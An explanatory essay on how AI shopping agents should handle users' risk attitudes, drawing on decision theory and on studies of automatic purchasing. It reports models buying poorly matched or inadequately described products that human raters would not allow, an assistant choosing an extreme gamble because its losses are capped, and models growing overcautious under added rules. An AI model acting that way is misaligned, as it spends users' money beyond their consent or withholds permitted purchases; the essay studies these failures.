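The philosopher Lara Buchak's formula for applying a risk attitude is called risk-weighted expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) explains it as a calculation that starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. An ordinary average multiplies each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's formula first applies a risk function, r, to that probability. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², Buchak's working example, improvements count for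 less, which represents a risk-averse user.

With the cheap ticket, the worst outcome is paying 400 euros, and there is an 85% chance of paying 200 less. For a user with r(p) = p², the ticket counts as a cost of

400 − 0.85² × 200 = 255.50 euros

The refundable ticket still counts as 240 euros because its cost is certain, so this user should buy it. Squaring gives the average result if the user tried the ticket twice and had to accept the worse outcome. The chance of at least one change of plans in two tries is 27.75%, so the user treats a 15% risk as if it were almost twice as large.

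A user who cares only about the average outcome should switch to the refundable ticket when the chance of a change exceeds 20%. A risk-averse user with r(p) = p² should switch at about 10.6%. Between those two figures, an agent would book the refundable ticket for the second user but not the first, even if the facts about the flight were the same.

### Caution from a curved utility function

The more traditional explanation of caution is that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Expected utility theory multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. If each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, losing 200 euros hurts more than gaining 200 helps. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who takes a guaranteed £100 over a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, but the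 first £100 may add more utility than the next £200.

This kind of caution depends on how much money the user has. With logarithmic utility, a common choice in which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, a user with 20,000 euros would treat the cheap ticket as costing 230.13 euros. A user with 1,000 euros would treat it as costing about 234 euros and would still choose it. The refundable ticket is better only for a user with less than about 590 euros. Buchak's formula, as applied above, gives 255.50 euros regardless of the user's wealth.

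Many people's choices are hard to explain with a utility curve alone. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no fixed set of utilities for the amounts fits both answers. A risk function such as r(p) = p² can fit them, because r(p) falls more than nine times as much when p drops from 100% to 99% as when it drops from 11% to 10%.

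Each extra dollar is usually worth less to a person than the last, which explains some caution about risk. Thoma calls any caution beyond that "pure" risk aversion. Some economists define utility as whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices, so their utility curves can include pure risk aversion too. The difference matters to a shopping agent because a pay rise may make a cautious user bolder if the caution comes from the falling value of extra dollars, but not if it is pure risk aversion.

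An agent can't tell from a single booking which explanation is right. A user who takes the refundable ticket may be short of money or have a risk function like Buchak's. They may also just hate rebooking, and anyone who would pay more than 67 euros to avoid it should buy the refundable ticket. In that case the agent has missed an attribute, and it should not make the user's investments more cautious because of the booking.

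### A stand-in for the user or a tool with limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's risk attitude. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude as closely as it can. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or limits its risk attitude, and users choose among a few versions.

The tool is modeled on a menu of pension funds. One such menu, from the broker Charles Schwab, showed how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. The conservative portfolio would have reached $389,519 with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one $892,028 with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Users can understand that choice without knowing what a risk function is. A travel agent of this type could publish how often each version's users missed flights and how long they waited at airports.

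The choice between the two models depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a strategy for ending up with enough money, but if they also care about not having their savings put at risk, they have lost something even though the bet paid off. People who hold the second view have more reason to want a proxy.

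Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool because some users would want reckless agents and because risk attitudes are hard to measure. The first reason is strong for self-driving cars but weak for plane tickets, where a reckless user mostly loses their own money. The case for a tool in shopping therefore rests mainly on how hard risk attitudes are to measure.

Buchak proposes that when someone's attitude to risk is unknown, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Buchak's example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can fix the belts and arrive late without their permission, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Under this rule, an agent buying a ticket for a stranger should choose the refundable one.

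Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing out on a gain can harm people too. A client whose adviser is too timid ends up with less money on average and has grounds to complain. Treating that harm as less serious than a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

The rule also needs a limit on how much caution counts as reasonable, because the formula doesn't set one. Suppose the shop offers a warranty on machine B that covers one 150-euro repair, and there is a 10% chance that the user will need that repair. The expected repair bill is 15 euros. A user with r(p) = p² would pay up to 28.50 euros for the warranty, and one with r(p) = p⁵ would pay up to 61 euros. An agent that always assumed the more cautious attitude would buy a lot of overpriced warranties.

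### Why made-up gambles are a poor guide

An obvious way to measure risk attitudes is to ask people to choose between gambles. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants choose between a safe option and a risky one in each of ten rows. The safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should switch to the risky option in row five, and a cautious person switches later. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions.

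In Holt and Laury's experiment, participants were more cautious when they would really receive the money, and became more so as the real stakes rose. When the money was imaginary, larger stakes made little difference. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing imaginary choices usually underestimate how much they will avoid risk. An agent that estimated a user's risk tolerance from a quiz about imaginary choices would therefore tend to take more risks than the user wants, especially with expensive purchases.

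The methods also give conflicting results. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people are more cautious when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one, and that even the ranking of participants by caution changes with the method. This resembles the casino experiment, in which players chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. An agent can't correct such answers by adding a fixed amount of caution, because it lacks information about whose answers are most wrong.

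Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks in general works better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany this question, and the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude and predicted their behaviour in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and finance had correlations of about 0.5, and a single factor explained about 60% of the variation between people. The rest depended on the area, so someone who is relaxed about catching planes may be very careful with a pension.

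Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with a rating of the user's risk tolerance from 0 to 10 and assigning the user to one of five broad classes. For an international flight, users in the most cautious class might arrive six hours early, and those in the boldest class one hour early. The agent would then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area separately. After a bad result, it could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether they still want it to make such decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues had not yet tested this method.

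For a single ticket, the agent can skip the rating and offer a real choice with the user's own money: "There's about a 15% chance you'll need to change this. Would you pay 40 euros more for a refundable ticket?" If half of users care only about the average outcome and half have the risk function r(p) = p², the value of information is about 5 euros, which is probably enough to justify one short question.

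### One ticket or a thousand

Copying each user's caution can produce worse results for users as a group. Thoma illustrates this with a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. All lives are equally valuable, so caution can't be justified here by counting each extra life saved for less. Many people would still save the one, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral.

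Now suppose a designer has to program the same choice for 100 separate accidents. The cautious rule saves 100 people. The other rule saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Choosing the cautious rule now looks unreasonable, although each decision is the same as before.

An agent could act for the individual user or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a developer or regulator. Thoma calls choosing between them the moral proxy problem. An agent acting for the user may need to be cautious, but one acting for the developer must choose the option with the best average outcome, because across many agents that almost certainly gives a better total. Respecting individual caution can mean more deaths overall, while ignoring it lets companies or governments impose choices about which people reasonably disagree. It also seems unfair to hold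 users responsible for a decision that makes sense only when combined with thousands of others.

The same applies to plane tickets. If an agent buys 1,000 of the cheap tickets, it saves 10,000 euros on average compared with refundable ones. If the travellers' plans change independently, the chance that the cheap tickets cost more in total is only about 1 in 100,000. But a strike could disrupt everyone's plans at once, and then buying many tickets would offer much less protection. Thoma's examples also assume independent risks.

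This problem can arise with a single frequent traveller. Suppose a user with r(p) = p² makes 20 such trips a year. If the agent judges each trip separately, the cheap tickets have a total risk-weighted cost of 5,110 euros, against 4,800 for the refundable ones. If it applies the same risk function to the whole year, that cost falls to about 4,777 euros, because changes of plan partly average out. The agent should therefore buy this user the cheap tickets, even though it should buy the refundable one if the user were making only one trip.

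The average is less reassuring when the choices are made for 1,000 different travellers, because about 150 of them will pay 400 euros each and the savings of the other 850 don't help them. Since the losses are in money rather than lives, a developer can fix this by sharing the risk. If every traveller paid 235 euros into a common fund that bought the cheap tickets and any replacements, each would have a fixed cost below 240 euros, and the fund would run short only about 1% of the time. Without such a fund, a developer who ignores users' caution to improve the total makes some users pay more so that others can save.

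Clatterbuck and colleagues treat control over risk as a matter of degree. A developer could follow users within limits, or start from a default that users can partly adjust. Two years earlier, Thoma argued that even a negotiated compromise has to begin by settling whether the decision is about one case or many. Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that automation may change people's attitudes to risk. Many people refuse a coin toss that wins 1,000 dollars or loses 750, but would accept 100 such tosses, each worth 125 dollars on average. If agents let people make many more decisions of the same kind, choosing by the average outcome becomes more sensible for individuals too.

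Telling an agent to go by the average may not be enough to make it do so. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when a budget runs out. In one example, an assistant scores its user's satisfaction and has 10 points left before the user gives up on it. It has one answer still to give:

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
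|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | **7** | 8 |
| Extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | **9** |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. With more rounds to come, an agent with the same goal can become cautious instead, because surviving lets it earn more later. A shopping agent could also have a bad incentive to take large risks if its score stopped falling once it had spent its budget, while the user still had to pay the cancellation fees.

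### Buying without asking

Once the agent has chosen an option, it still has to decide whether to buy it without asking. If it can't reach the user, it can make a reversible purchase so that the user, rather than the agent, decides whether to take the risk. For example, it can buy the refundable ticket and let the user exchange it later for the cheap one. The exchange costs nothing if the airline refunds the full price and the cheap fare is still available.

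In *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026), Shimizu and colleagues varied reversibility and other conditions. They started from the favourable cases mentioned earlier, in which 37 of the 63 human judgements still withheld permission for automatic purchase. They then changed one condition at a time and combined some of the changes. In all, fifteen people role-playing the shopper made 1,110 judgements on 270 cases. The researchers also tested sixteen models.

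The models were much more willing to buy. When the instruction simply asked them to complete the purchase of a suitable item, they did so in 94% of the favourable cases. In the main test, they also bought 89% of products described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, whereas only 29% of human judgements allowed this. The instructions in that test said that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to be contacted unless necessary, which partly explains the result but is a poor reason to buy clothes the user won't like.

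Missing product information deterred some models more than a poor match to the shopper's taste did. The Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models bought between 57% and 77% of the poor matches, but bought nothing when there was no information about the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. Other models bought anyway. In 60% of purchases where the information was missing or contradictory, the model had recorded the problem before buying, so better reading of product pages wouldn't prevent those purchases.

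Price hardly affected the models' choices below the shopper's stated limit, at least when the instructions allowed them some freedom. At 20% above the limit, purchases fell to 0.4%. This matches the earlier finding that agents follow hard limits better than they weigh trade-offs. If a user says "up to 600 euros", the agent may therefore spend 590 with little regard for price.

The wording of the instruction had the largest effect on final sales. Models held back from buying 92% of non-returnable clothes and 81% of non-refundable hotel rooms under the most cautious instruction, but only 17% and 10% under the most permissive one, which told them not to bother checking. A low-stock warning also made models more willing to buy products with missing information, but made people more careful.

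Shimizu and colleagues had a cheaper second model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask before buying. This stopped every purchase with inadequate information and required about a quarter as many confirmation requests as always asking. The check would probably work less well in a real shop, because the researchers wrote product descriptions that clearly did or didn't contain the answer. It also doesn't cover price, taste or whether the shopper can return the product.

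### Why the raters disagreed

Any two raters gave the same answer only about half the time, and they were unanimous in only a fifth of cases:

| What changed | Pairs of raters who agreed | Unanimous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Final sale | 71% | 53% |
| Missing or conflicting information | 56% | 27% |
| Low stock | 55% | 27% |
| Normal price, higher or lower | 39% | 7% |
| Suspiciously low price from an unrated seller | 35% | 0% |
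| Poor match to taste | 34% | 0% |

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost everyone gives the same answer, because most of that agreement is then counted as chance. On final sales it was only 0.03, even though nearly all raters chose to confirm first.

Low agreement could mean that people have different standards or that they answer carelessly. Shimizu and colleagues argue that standards differ, because they could partly predict a rater's answers from that person's other answers, which would be impossible if the answers were random. But nobody judged the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement would disappear if people reconsidered their answers.

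The results are also limited because the raters were role-playing. They followed someone else's profile, spent no money and never had to return a bad purchase. If they resemble Holt and Laury's participants, they would be more cautious with their own money, and the models' behaviour would look even worse. Real users might also become less cautious after an agent had made several good purchases. Shimizu and colleagues cite evidence that judgements about invented scenarios matched real behaviour in at least one other field, but this may not hold for shopping.

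The raters came from the researchers' own network, and two of the fifteen, who supplied 30% of the judgements, also wrote the paper. Leaving those two out changes little. In the favourable cases, the other raters still withheld permission for automatic purchase in 25 of their 45 judgements.

### Learning one person's limits

If people have different standards, an agent needs to learn each user's. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each rater's answers and tested whether it could predict if that person would allow an automatic purchase in cases the model hadn't seen. After 30 to 40 answers, the median accuracy was 0.79, and individual raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

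That is less impressive than it sounds, since always guessing a rater's more common answer scores about 0.68. The best single combination of model and instruction reached 0.72. A version that used shrinkage, starting from the other raters' answers, reached 0.82. Personal answers therefore help, but an agent with an accuracy of 0.79 would still misjudge about one purchase in five.

The researchers also turned each rater's answers into a short list of rules, such as confirming before any non-returnable purchase, and gave it to the models. The table shows how often some of them bought in cases where the rater had not allowed it:

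| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, but they also became more hesitant, and the share of permitted purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers took the rules from the same cases they used for the test, so the figures measure how well models follow rules, not how well the rules would work on new purchases.

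What an agent learns about buying clothes may not help it book hotels. Overall, raters allowed automatic booking in 50% of hotel judgements but automatic purchase in only 25% of clothing judgements. One rater, a member of the research team, judged enough cases to test separately how well a model could predict their answers (don't buy, confirm first or buy). The predictions were right 83% to 91% of the time when the model had learned from the same domain, but only 31% to 32% of the time when it had learned from the other domain, which is no better than guessing among the three answers.

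Few people would answer 30 questions before their first purchase and 30 more before booking a hotel, so for a new user the agent could start with the rule that raters agreed on most. It could also ask before buying anything the user can't return or cancel.
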